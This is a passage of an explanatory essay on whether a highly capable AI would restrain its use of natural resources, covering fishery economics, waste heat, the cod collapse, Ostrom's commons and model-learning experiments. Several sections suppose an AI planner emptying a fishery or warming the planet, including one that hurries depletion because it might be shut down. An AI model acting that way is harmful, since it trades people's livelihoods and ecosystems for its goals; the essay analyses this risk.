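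A less ambitious argument seems to me harder to dismiss. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that sensitivity to the moral features of a situation may develop together with sensitivity to its other features. If so, a system could acquire decent values by default as it becomes capable, even if an immoral superintelligence remained possible. Dung answers that developers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to excel at almost any reward, including pointless ones, but leaves open whether this holds for systems that can handle a wide range of real-world tasks.

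Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that today's language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because the people who wrote their training text mostly proposed things their readers would find acceptable. In his example, a model asked to design a paperclip factory won't suggest human flesh as a raw material, since ordinary writing doesn't make that a plausible next step. He adds that no agent could pursue a goal like "remove every obstacle", because the list of possible obstacles, from rust to nesting birds, never ends.

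The point about obstacles doesn't show that a planner would conserve a resource. A fishing company can't list every obstacle either, and it can still empty a bay using rough plans and rules of thumb. The argument about values is better, but it covers acts that people find outrageous, and depleting a resource is often respectable. Ordinary writing is full of sensible plans for mines, reservoirs and larger trawlers. A model that had absorbed ordinary human values might well build a factory on a marsh, even though it would avoid using human flesh.

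Alessandro Morari's *Intelligence Entails Ethics* (2026) comes closest to the argument from competence. He adds that an accurate model of the world must include the system itself and whatever it depends on, and he regards failure to act on that knowledge as a lack of intelligence. He calls the resulting concern for the system's surroundings ethical cognition, but he also describes it as accurate self-interested reasoning, which makes it prudence in the terms used here. Whether prudence favours protecting the ecosystem depends on the numbers, which are easy to calculate for a simple fishery.

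### When it pays to take everything

In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark asked what a profit-maximising owner would do with a living resource. He assumed that the owner has no rivals who could catch the fish left behind, and knows exactly how the stock grows. Any depletion is therefore deliberate, not the result of error or competition.

Let S be the size of the stock. A common formula for its yearly regrowth, which Diekert (2013) calls probably the most widely used, is the logistic model:

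F(S) = rS(1 − S/K)

Here K is the largest stock the ecosystem can support, and r is the growth rate when the stock is very small and food is plentiful. Regrowth is zero when there are no fish and also at K, where births equal deaths. It peaks at rK/4, when the stock is half of K. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest that regrowth can replace indefinitely.

The owner also discounts the future. With a discount rate δ of 5 per cent a year, 1.05 units next year are worth the same as one unit now. The discount factor γ, the weight on a payoff one year later, is 1/(1 + δ), or about 0.952. One unit every year for ever, starting next year, is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/δ.

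Suppose that catching fish costs nothing and each unit sells for 1. The owner starts with a full stock of K, cuts it to S at once, and from then on takes each year's regrowth. The plan is worth

V(S) = (K − S) + F(S)/δ

Leaving one more unit in the water loses 1 now and changes every later catch by F′(S), the slope of the growth curve, which is worth F′(S)/δ. The owner should go on leaving fish until the two are equal, which happens when F′(S) = δ. For logistic growth F′(S) = r(1 − 2S/K), so the best lasting stock is

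S* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r)

If δ is at least as large as r, the formula gives zero or less, and the best plan is to take everything. Berck's *Optimal Management of Renewable Resources with Growing Demand and Stock Externalities* (1979) describes the rule as one of capital markets. Fish in the sea are like money in an account, and an owner who can earn more elsewhere withdraws it all to invest there.

If K = 100 and r = 0.05, a patient owner with δ = 0.01 keeps a stock of 40, which regrows by 1.2 a year. Harvesting 60 now and 1.2 every year after is worth 60 + 1.2/0.01 = 180, compared with 100 for taking everything at once. Keeping 50, the stock with the maximum sustainable yield, would be worth slightly less, at 50 + 1.25/0.01 = 175.

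With δ = 0.10, the conclusion reverses. Keeping 50 is worth 50 + 1.25/0.10 = 62.5, keeping 10 is worth 90 + 0.45/0.10 = 94.5, and taking everything is worth 100. This owner therefore empties the fishery, despite understanding it as well as the patient owner does.

Patience is also a limited safeguard. As the discount rate δ approaches zero, the optimal stock S* approaches 50 but never exceeds it. An owner who valued the year 3000 as much as today would still remove half of the natural stock, because the reduced population grows faster. The calculation leaves out seabirds and anything else that depended on the half removed.

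### What would set an AI's discount rate

In reinforcement learning the developer often chooses γ directly, and 0.99 is a common setting. The discount applies at each step, so the planner's patience depends on how long a step lasts. If a step is a month, a payoff a year away gets a weight of 0.99¹², or 0.886, which corresponds to an annual δ of about 13 per cent. If a step is a day, the weight is under 0.03. A planner with either discount rate would empty the example fishery. A trained system doesn't necessarily plan with the discount factor used to train it, but its training would have rewarded such choices.

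A system with no impatience may still act as if its discount rate δ were high. Suppose it can sell fish, buy chips and earn 10 per cent a year, while the fish stock grows by at most 5 per cent. Selling the fish leaves it with more of almost anything it might want later. The better a system is at investing, the faster a species must grow to be worth keeping, so greater competence can make depletion more attractive. Clark considered the case of blue whales, which breed so slowly that even ordinary rates of return exceed their growth rate.

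Competition could have the same effect. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* argues that markets select for firms that retain and reinvest the most earnings, so AI-run firms could end up pursuing growth even if no programmer chose that goal.

Rising prices offer a resource some protection. If the price of fish is expected to rise by 3 per cent a year, fish left in the water gain value at that rate in addition to the value added by their growth. But the same paper predicts that advanced technology will reproduce the properties that make a biological resource valuable, and a good substitute would stop the price from rising.

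### Costs, uncertainty and the value of a living stock

Clark's starkest result assumes free harvesting, whereas real fish become harder to find as they become scarcer. Suppose that catching one unit costs c/S, with c = 20. That is a fifth of the selling price when the stock is full and the whole price when the stock is down to 20. Leaving a fish now also makes later catches cheaper, which adds a term to the rule:

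F′(S) + cF(S)/[S(S − c)] = δ

Teaching notes from Montclair State University call the two terms on the left the resource's internal rate of return. For the same fishery the best stocks are:

| Discount rate δ | Discount factor γ | Stock kept if harvesting is free | Stock kept if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 40 | 54 |
| 0.03 | 0.971 | 20 | 44 |
| 0.04 | 0.962 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 0.952 | 0 | 37 |
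| 0.10 | 0.909 | 0 | 29 |

Costs therefore make a large difference. *Maximizing the Present Value of Resource Rent in a Gordon-Schaefer Model* (Eide, 2011) shows that two familiar outcomes are the extremes of this model. With no discounting, the owner keeps the stock at 60, which gives the largest yearly profit. With unlimited discounting, the owner fishes the stock down to 20 but no further, because profit disappears there, as it would if anyone could fish freely. *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith* (Sinn, 1982) likewise shows that a well-known proof that extinction can be optimal depended on unusual assumptions about harvesting. Under a more standard assumption, even a species that grows very slowly should survive.

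But this protection depends on the last fish being hard to catch, and better technology makes them easier to catch. If drones and sonar cut c from 20 to 2, the owner with δ = 0.10 keeps a stock of about 4 instead of 29. The efficiency drive that Omohundro describes would lead a capable AI to look for such savings.

A well-informed planner may also exhaust a resource because the stock is already small. Maureen Cropper shows in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* that when a species has a minimum viable population, below which it can't sustain itself, and the starting stock is small enough, the most profitable plan is to harvest it to extinction, regardless of the discount rate. A stock just above the minimum grows too slowly for waiting to be more profitable than harvesting now.

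The effect of sales on price, by contrast, favours spreading the catch over many years. The simple model lets the owner sell 60 units in one day at the full price, but in practice a glut lowers the price. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser allow for this in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* and find that when the discount rate exceeds the species' growth potential, extinction is optimal only if the initial stock is small.

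Uncertainty can favour either course. A planner unsure where a fishery collapses has reason to keep a margin. But a planner unsure of its own future has reason to hurry. Let δ be 0.01, and suppose there is a 4 per cent chance each year that a rival seizes the fishery or the operator shuts the AI down. A payoff next year then has a weight of 0.96/1.01, or 0.950, the same as with a discount rate of about 5.2 per cent. The owner who would have kept 40 now takes everything. (This doesn't apply if the AI's goal would be served just as well by fish left for its successor.)

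A planner has another reason to wait when a loss is irreversible. Suppose a forest is worth 100 as timber, and there is a 5 per cent chance that research next year will show that a plant in it makes the forest worth 1,000 intact. At a 10 per cent discount rate, waiting is worth (0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 1,000)/1.10, or about 132, so a self-interested planner leaves the trees standing for now and fells them a year later if the research finds nothing.

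The most direct remedy is to count the living stock as valuable. If each unit left in the water gives a benefit v every year and harvesting is free, the best stock S satisfies F′(S) + v = δ. With δ = 0.10 and r = 0.05, the owner keeps some fish only if v exceeds 0.05. The best stock is 10 at v = 0.06 and 50 at v = 0.10, and at v = 0.15 the owner leaves all 100. The benefit might be a service, such as fish keeping algae in check, or concern for the fish themselves. Either way, a person or a training process has to put v into the goal, because better knowledge of r and K doesn't supply it.

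Language-model agents have also managed simulated fisheries, and their results, covered later, show whether they behave anything like these owners.

### Waste heat and the room below a limit

A planner can let a fishery collapse because it wants something else more. Waste heat poses a different problem. The planner takes a limit seriously, but people suffer at temperatures far below the limit that matters to the planner.

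Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The world uses about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. The Earth absorbs roughly 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night, or about 120,000 TW over its whole surface. Human energy use is therefore about one six-thousandth of that.

If energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, or roughly tenfold each century, it takes ln x / ln 1.023 years to grow by a factor of x. It would reach 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, or 1,200 TW, after growing by a factor of 60, which takes 180 years. It would reach 100 per cent after growing by a factor of 6,000, which takes about 383 years. These figures assume steady growth and are not forecasts. At 10 per cent a year, a pace some people expect from an economy run by AI, energy use would reach the same levels after 43 and 91 years.

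The planet can shed the extra heat only by getting warmer. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin, so 1 per cent more heat means a temperature about 0.25 per cent higher. That is 0.7 degrees of warming from today's average of 288 K, or 15°C. With 100 per cent more heat, the warming would be more than 50 degrees. Neither figure includes feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would add to the warming.

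By the same arithmetic, an AI that accepted Lovelock's limit of 47°C could release about 63,000 TW before reaching it, after some 354 years of growth at 2.3 per cent. Five degrees of warming, enough to damage farming severely, would take only about 8,600 TW, reached after 266 years. About 86 per cent of the heat output the AI could allow itself is therefore above the level that badly harms people. An AI could know its limit and stay below it by a decent safety margin, and still make the planet miserable for people for decades.

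William Zhu and Lei Zhu, in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), describe a policy of this kind. On what they call the accelerationist curve, society treats any unused capacity to shed heat as "wasted compute capacity" and expands computing almost to the planet's limit. They contrast it with a curve that is equally consistent with the physics, but on which society keeps a large part of the savings from efficiency as a margin.

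Changing the energy source can postpone the problem. Zhu and Zhu note that solar panels and wind turbines on Earth mostly redirect heat that would have arrived anyway, whereas fossil and nuclear fuels add heat. Fusion and solar power beamed from space would also add heat. However, if solar panels on Earth averaged 40 watts per square metre, they would have to cover 30 million square kilometres, about the area of Africa, to supply 1,200 TW.

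### A claimed countdown of six and a half years

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), by the same two writers, gives a far shorter timetable than 180 years. They calculate that heat building up on the Earth will cross a critical ecological threshold in less than 6.5 years, and that uncontrolled growth of AI could shorten this to four or five years.

Zhu and Zhu say that 0.3 degrees of warming remain before the world is 1.5 degrees warmer than in pre-industrial times. They multiply this by an estimate of the climate's heat capacity, 4.76 × 10²³ joules per degree, to get a remaining allowance of about 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth currently absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it sends back to space, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. At this rate, the allowance would run out in 6.5 years.

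The division is correct, but it measures global warming, not the waste heat of computers. A gain of 1.36 watts per square metre is about 694 TW over the whole planet, almost 35 times all human energy use. Most of it is heat from sunlight trapped by greenhouse gases. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that carbon emissions are the main driver and that AI's waste heat is currently minor, yet in their equation they label the whole baseline as human waste heat.

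The shorter timetable is inconsistent with their own figures. To use up the allowance in five years instead of 6.5, AI would have to add more than 200 TW on average, starting now. To use it up in four, it would have to add about 430 TW. These additions are between 10 and 22 times the world's total energy use. At 2.3 per cent annual growth, total human energy use would rise by about 3 TW over the 6.5 years.

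The threshold is also less definite than the countdown implies. Governments adopted 1.5 degrees as a target, and the risk of passing tipping points rises as the planet warms, but there is no known temperature at which the global ecosystem collapses all at once. Warming may well reach 1.5 degrees in only a few years. If so, AI's urgent effect on warming is through the carbon dioxide emitted by its power supply, and a planner that tracked only waste heat would miss those emissions.

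## How organisms and human societies have met their limits

Organisms have run into limits many times. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska, where they had no predators. The biologist David Klein counted about 6,000 in 1963, by which time they were eating lichen much faster than it grew back. When he counted again after a severe winter and mass starvation, there were 42.

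Human societies are a better comparison for an advanced AI than reindeer are, because people can estimate how fast a resource such as lichen regrows, but the comparison is still only an analogy. People may overshoot a limit out of ignorance, because those in charge gain by carrying on (a problem of incentives), or because each user is willing to stop only if the others do (a problem of coordination). Of these causes, ignorance is the one that more intelligence would most obviously remedy, so it matters how often ignorance was to blame.

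### The northern cod

Europeans fished for cod off Newfoundland for about 500 years. The catch from the largest stock, the northern cod, peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, when foreign trawlers took most of it. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast, which held most of the stock, and set yearly quotas meant to let the stock recover. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery because few fish were left, and around 30,000 people lost their jobs.

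Ignorance played a large part at first. Through most of the 1980s, government scientists thought the cod stock was much bigger than it was. They relied partly on how much commercial trawlers caught per hour, which can hide a decline. If the stock halves while better sonar doubles the share of it a trawler catches in an hour, the hourly catch stays the same. Researchers dispute how much this error contributed. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, warns that the available data do not support every lesson people have drawn from the cod.

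By early 1989 the scientists had corrected their estimate. They advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous year's 266,000. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000, citing the jobs at stake. The government then appointed the Northern Cod Review Panel, which examined why the advice had changed so much and in 1990 recommended a quota of about 190,000 tonnes, still about 50 percent more than the scientists had advised.

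John Crosbie, the minister who closed the fishery, blamed foreign fleets, notably those of Spain and Portugal. Others blamed cold water for killing young fish. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman tested the cold-water explanation in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, which examined six Canadian cod populations that had collapsed by 1993. They found no difference between the number of young fish joining each population before the collapse and the number in earlier years, although their method would almost certainly have detected a fall of 20 per cent. Their wider review of 20 stocks, *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic*, found that fishing had been killing cod at a very high rate in the years before the stocks reached their lowest point.

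Incentives also affected what the public learned. *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?*, by the biologist Jeffrey Hutchings and two colleagues, documents non-scientific influence on how the government presented its cod research and concludes that this harmed efforts to sustain the stock. In *Tensions in the communication of science advice*, Hutchings (2022) recalls that in 1992 weakly supported theories about the collapse seemed to be dampening institutional enthusiasm for research on overfishing.

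So ignorance explains much of the overfishing before 1989, and incentives explain most of it afterwards. Coordination mattered less, because one government controlled most of the stock. The cod is an awkward case for the argument from competence, because a single manager received a roughly correct warning and still set a quota 88 per cent above the advice. The job losses from a lower quota would have come at once and the benefit years later. Canada did not reopen the commercial fishery until 2024, with a quota of 18,000 tonnes.

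### Seven boundaries out of nine

The planetary boundaries framework, which Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009, applies the idea of a safe limit to the whole Earth. They chose nine processes that keep the planet in roughly the state in which farming and cities developed. For every process except chemical pollution and airborne particles, they estimated how far people could alter it before the risk of serious damage began to rise. Researchers have since set boundaries for those two. According to the Planetary Health Check (2026), a yearly assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, people have now crossed seven of the nine boundaries.

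Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* lists the seven boundaries that humans have crossed. Four are in the high-risk zone: climate change, damage to the living world, disruption of nutrient cycles, and synthetic chemicals and other new substances. The other three are land use, fresh water and ocean acidification. Only ozone depletion and airborne particles remain within their boundaries. The count rose from six in 2024 to seven in 2025, when the assessment added ocean acidification.

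The framework's designers set each boundary on the cautious side of the estimated danger, so it isn't the same as an ecological threshold. Crossing one doesn't bring drastic change overnight, according to IEMA's *six out of nine planetary boundaries breached scientists warn*. The count of crossed boundaries treats very different problems as equal. The trend is more worrying than the total, because all seven crossed boundaries are at their worst recorded levels, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken*. It quotes Rockström as saying "we do have the knowledge, capacity and solutions to change course".

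He is mostly right about climate change, where ignorance is no longer the main obstacle. According to the latest UN assessment, reported in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the world would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 18 per cent between 2025 and 2030 to keep the overshoot above the 1.5°C target as small as possible. If every country kept its current pledge in full, emissions would fall by 5 to 8 per cent. Emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes, almost exactly the same as the year before.

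The same assessment estimates that five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate add about 0.1 degrees to peak warming. If a country responsible for 1 per cent of these emissions stopped them completely for five years, it would bear the whole cost and lower peak warming by about 0.001 degrees. Each country can correctly conclude that stopping alone isn't worth the cost, and all of them can still end up in a hotter world that none of them wanted. This is a coordination failure, and the profits from selling fossil fuels add an incentive problem. Ignorance plays a bigger role with synthetic chemicals, because companies bring new substances to market faster than anyone can test them.

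### Why the ozone layer is recovering

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production of these chemicals. They signed it before researchers had firmly established what caused the hole, when the science was less certain than climate science is now.

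Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. The atmosphere responds slowly and unevenly. According to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, the 2025 ozone hole was one of the weakest since 1992, with a peak shortfall of 36.7 million tonnes of ozone against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979, which the Ozone Secretariat attributes mainly to a strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes an estimate that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals were still at their 2000 peak, and gives the 2070s as the expected date of recovery.

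Incentives made agreement unusually easy. In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controls would cost the country about $21 billion and bring more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, even if no other country joined. The large chemical firms could also sell substitutes. Industry has continued to support the treaty. Bartels reports in *The Ozone Hole Is Steadily Shrinking because of Global Efforts* that industry groups asked President Trump to sign legislation bringing the United States into line with the treaty's latest amendment.

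The treaty was designed to get countries to act together. It restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so refusing to join became expensive. Poorer countries had extra time to make the change and later received money for it. In November 2026, governments agreed on a package of $695 million for 2027–2029, including $360 million in new money.

Gaps remain where the rules or the measurements are weak. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) uses better measurements to put the typical leak at 3.6 per cent, and calculates that this could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

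### The communities Elinor Ostrom studied

Agreements of this kind are much older than treaties. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied common-pool resources, in which many users draw on the same stock and whatever one takes is lost to the others. *Governing the Commons* (1990), her book on the subject, compared communities that had kept such a resource going for generations with others that had failed. Many economists had thought that users would ruin a shared resource unless a government controlled it or someone owned it.

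The Swiss village of Törbel succeeded in limiting grazing on its shared summer pasture. Since 1517 its rules have barred villagers from sending more cows there than they can feed through the winter. Each family's winter hay comes from its own land, so neighbours can easily check how many cows it may send. The official who catches someone breaking the rule may keep half the fine.

Ostrom found eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to meet:

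1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more to the upkeep.
3. Most of the people who must follow the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors watch both the resource and its users, and are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
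6. Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
7. Higher authorities let the users organise themselves.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, local groups work within larger ones.

Ostrom found that first fines were often trivial, which is surprising if fines alone are supposed to deter cheating. Suppose an extra cow on the pasture is worth 100 francs to its owner, and the chance of getting caught is 5 per cent. The fine would have to exceed 2,000 francs to make cheating unprofitable on average. Detection mattered more than the size of the fine because, Ostrom argued, most users were willing to comply as long as they could see others complying, and monitoring gave them this assurance.

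She worked from only a modest number of case studies and did not claim that all eight conditions were necessary. The resources she studied were small, with between 50 and 15,000 users who depended heavily on them. A 2010 review by Michael Cox and colleagues found that 91 later studies largely supported the conditions. The Montreal Protocol suggests that some of them can work for the whole planet, since its members meet every year, adjust the rules and report their production. But monitoring is again a weak point. The Ozone Secretariat describes a continuing gap between countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, and the amount that scientists observe in the air.

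Many people have overgrazed pastures they knew well. The villagers of Törbel knew theirs well too, but they also had a rule, a way to check that people followed it, and a reason to expect that their children would need the grass. The experiments described later examine whether language-model agents can devise such rules for themselves.

### Do only restrained civilisations last?

A more general argument is that systems without restraint destroy themselves, so any civilisation or AI that lasts long enough must have learned to live within its limits. Some astronomers and philosophers have used this idea to explain why nobody has seen aliens.

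The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why people have seen no other civilisations. A civilisation able to travel between stars could spread through the galaxy in 1 to 100 million years, and the galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old, so one should have reached Earth by now. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, reply that this reasoning assumes exponential growth, which may be impossible to sustain. Civilisations that grow fast would then either slow down or collapse. The galaxy could contain many slow-growing civilisations, and the ruins of others, that people have not seen.

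Simple geometry supports their doubt about exponential growth. Suppose a civilisation spreads outwards in all directions at a constant speed. After t years, the volume it occupies grows by a fraction of about 3/t a year. If its consumption grows by 2.3 per cent a year, then after roughly 130 years consumption is growing faster than that volume, whatever the speed of expansion, and must eventually exceed the supply.

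Haqq-Misra and Baum cite the !Kung San of the Kalahari as evidence that an intelligent society can grow slowly, and Easter Island as an example of a society that collapsed after depleting its resources. But a 2024 study of 15 ancient genomes from the island found no sign of a population crash before Europeans arrived.

*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) raises a stronger objection, arguing that ships can carry so little between stars that colonies would be largely independent, so one could collapse without bringing down the rest. It also discusses a civilisation that grows exponentially only at its frontier and levels off wherever resources run short. Such a civilisation could fill the galaxy even if every settled planet had stopped growing, and it might have destroyed the living things on each of them.

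Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett's *Asymptotic Burnout and Homeostatic Awakening* (2022) adds a mechanism from the study of cities. When a city doubles in population, its economic output and innovation tend to more than double. If a civilisation's size N grows in the same way, then

dN/dt = aNᵝ, with β greater than 1

Growth of this kind speeds up as N rises, and the equation gives an infinite size after a finite time of 1/[(β − 1)g], where g is the initial growth rate. With β = 1.15, a typical figure for cities, and g = 2 per cent a year, that time is 333 years. A real civilisation cannot become infinitely large, so it meets a crisis first. An innovation can avert the crisis and start a new period of growth, but if the civilisation is ten times larger by then, the next crisis is due in about 236 years. Wong and Bartlett expect a civilisation either to burn out when innovation can no longer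 keep up, or to turn from growth to homeostasis, which means keeping quantities near a target, where too much is as bad as too little.

Both arguments are speculative, since the absence of visible aliens has many other possible explanations, including that there are no aliens. The arguments are also less reassuring than they seem, because some of the civilisations that collapse in these accounts would have been far more capable than ours. If restraint is common among the survivors because the civilisations without it died out, then competence alone did not produce it.

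### When selection destroys the population

Selection can also work against restraint. Biologists use the term evolutionary suicide for cases in which natural selection favours a trait that drives the whole population extinct. A greedy individual gets the full benefit of what it takes but shares the damage with everyone else. Selection acts on current reproductive success, so the greedy individual's descendants become more common even as the population heads for collapse.

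The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* survives starvation by gathering into groups in which some cells become tough spores. In a 2003 laboratory study, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed normal bacteria with cheats that formed few spores alone but did better than their neighbours in a group. In some mixtures the cheats spread until too few cooperators were left, and the entire population died.

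A population can kill itself even without cheats. In 2018 Christoph Ratzke and colleagues described soil bacteria that acidified their surroundings so much as they grew that all of them could die within a day. Each cell was doing what had always helped its ancestors multiply, but slowing the bacteria's growth, in some cases with an antibiotic, saved them.

Natural selection sometimes produces moderation. In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to control its rabbits, and the original strain killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become dominant, because infected rabbits that lived longer passed the virus to more rabbits. These strains often still killed most of the rabbits they infected, because selection favoured mildness only as far as it helped the virus spread.

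Many strains of the virus spread among millions of rabbits, so the strains that spread poorly could die out while others survived. Selection for restraint between whole populations also needs many populations, so that some survive when others die out. Suppose 1,000 isolated ponds each hold one population, and 1 per cent of the populations happen to restrain themselves while the others die out. Ten survive, and their descendants can refill the empty ponds. With a single pond, there is a 99 per cent chance that the only population dies out, leaving no example of restraint to learn from and no descendants to inherit it.

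People have learned from past collapses because those collapses were local, and survivors elsewhere could see what had happened. There is only one Earth, so a global collapse would not offer that chance. Humanity's survival so far is also weak evidence that it is good at avoiding global collapse, because nobody would be around to count the failures. AI faces the same problem. Companies already select the AI systems that sell or perform well, but they do so over months, so an ecosystem that takes 40 years to fail has no influence on their choice. Thousands of copies of one model would not provide thousands of independent trials, because they would tend to make the same mistake together.

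### Which human failings an AI would share

An advanced AI would probably know more than the people in these cases did. It might have noticed sooner that the hourly catch of Canadian trawlers was hiding a decline in cod. An earlier warning could have saved the cod if someone had acted on it, but the problem after 1989 was that the minister with the authority to act had other priorities. An AI that advises a minister has no control over those priorities, and one that replaces the minister may have been given the same ones.

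Short lives and short terms in office make people neglect the distant future. An AI need not have either, but this advantage is limited because training or the prospect of shutdown can make even a long-lived system discount the future heavily, and its owners may still want results this quarter.

If competing firms or states ran the most capable AI systems, their rivalry would continue almost unchanged. An AI bargaining for one country would have the same 0.001 degrees at stake as a human negotiator, and might just be better at getting other countries to make the cuts. AI systems could perhaps verify one another's promises better than people can, which would help provide the assurance that Ostrom's villagers needed, but their owners would still have to want an agreement.

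Divided control is the failing a single dominant AI would be most likely to avoid, since it could set one quota for the whole ocean and keep to it. But Canada had almost sole control of the cod and still set the quota too high. Under a single controller, there would also be no independent user to object and no separately managed fishery to compare with when working out what went wrong.

People sometimes limit themselves because they would suffer from the damage, and an AI might lack that reason. The ozone treaty protected the people who negotiated it, and their voters, from skin cancer. The families of Törbel ate cheese from the cows on their pasture, so overgrazing would have threatened their own food. An AI can't get skin cancer and doesn't eat, so such losses would matter to it only if it depended on or cared about the people who suffered them.

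## Tests of whether models learn physical laws and system dynamics

To warn about the cod sooner, an AI would have needed accurate knowledge of how a cod stock behaves, including at population sizes nobody had recorded. The argument from competence assumes that capable systems will have this kind of knowledge. The clearest tests of it use planets, pendulums and falling balls, because physicists know the right answers exactly.

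### How to tell a law from an imitation

Good predictions don't show that a model has learned a law. Suppose a model trains on thousands of pendulums that swing no more than 20 degrees to either side. It learns that the period, the time for one complete swing, depends only on the pendulum's length. For any new pendulum swinging in the same range, its predictions will be within 1 per cent of the truth. But the rule is wrong, because wider swings take longer. At 60 degrees, it gives a period about 7 per cent too short.

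One way to expose the mistake is to test the model on cases unlike its training data, such as the 60-degree swing. Another is to give it a few examples of a related quantity and see how it fills in the rest. Given the force on a planet at one distance, someone who knows Newton's law of gravity can work out the force at every other distance, while someone who has only memorised the shapes of orbits would have to guess.

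### Accurate orbits and nonsensical gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used the second method in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It became very good at predicting a planet's next position. In solar systems it had never seen, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that repeated the planet's last position.

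Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the model a little further on a sample of true forces, then had it predict the others. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the forces, and the predictions for the rest were poor.

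They repeated the exercise on 10,000 other solar systems and ran a symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to match a set of numbers, on the model's predictions. The regression found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of them was Newton's law. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

The task was possible. No model could infer a planet's mass from positions alone, because the mass barely affects the planet's orbit. But Vafa and colleagues had supplied two true forces from each test system, which left only the distance to account for. They also tried a simple method that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples. That method had an advantage, since the transformer had to work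 out the distances itself.

Experiments with the board game Othello in the same paper suggest how a model can predict well while understanding little. Models trained on game transcripts nearly always proposed legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one of them to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one. To predict moves, the model had only needed to distinguish between boards that allowed different next moves.

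The same thing could happen with a fishery. Better sonar could keep catches steady while the stock shrank, as it could have done with the cod. A model trained to predict next year's catch from past catches would then be almost as accurate if it didn't distinguish a large stock from a small one, until there were too few fish to fill the quota.

### Why the orbit model missed the force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the data was encoded. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication that symbol 3,500 lies next to symbol 3,501. It had to learn how positions relate in space from scratch, and learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly find a law that depends on distance.

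Liu and colleagues gave a new transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors to the positions it saw in training, so that it would learn to recover from its own mistakes. With both changes, it made better predictions than a model that read symbols.

The new model learned different things depending on how many past positions it was given. The researchers tested this with probes, which are simple formulas for estimating a quantity from a network's internal numbers. With 100 past positions, probes recovered the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, they recovered the force almost perfectly. Two positions are enough in principle, because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, and applying Newton's laws requires no more of its history. Liu and colleagues compare the 100-position model to Kepler,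 who described orbits as ellipses, and the two-position model to Newton, who explained them.

The model that fitted ellipses made better long-range forecasts, because a curve through 100 points averages out small errors. Training a model to forecast well may therefore favour fitting a curve over learning the law. This experiment was also easier than the original, because every planet orbited the same star and the model did not have to infer any masses. A probe can also show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it.

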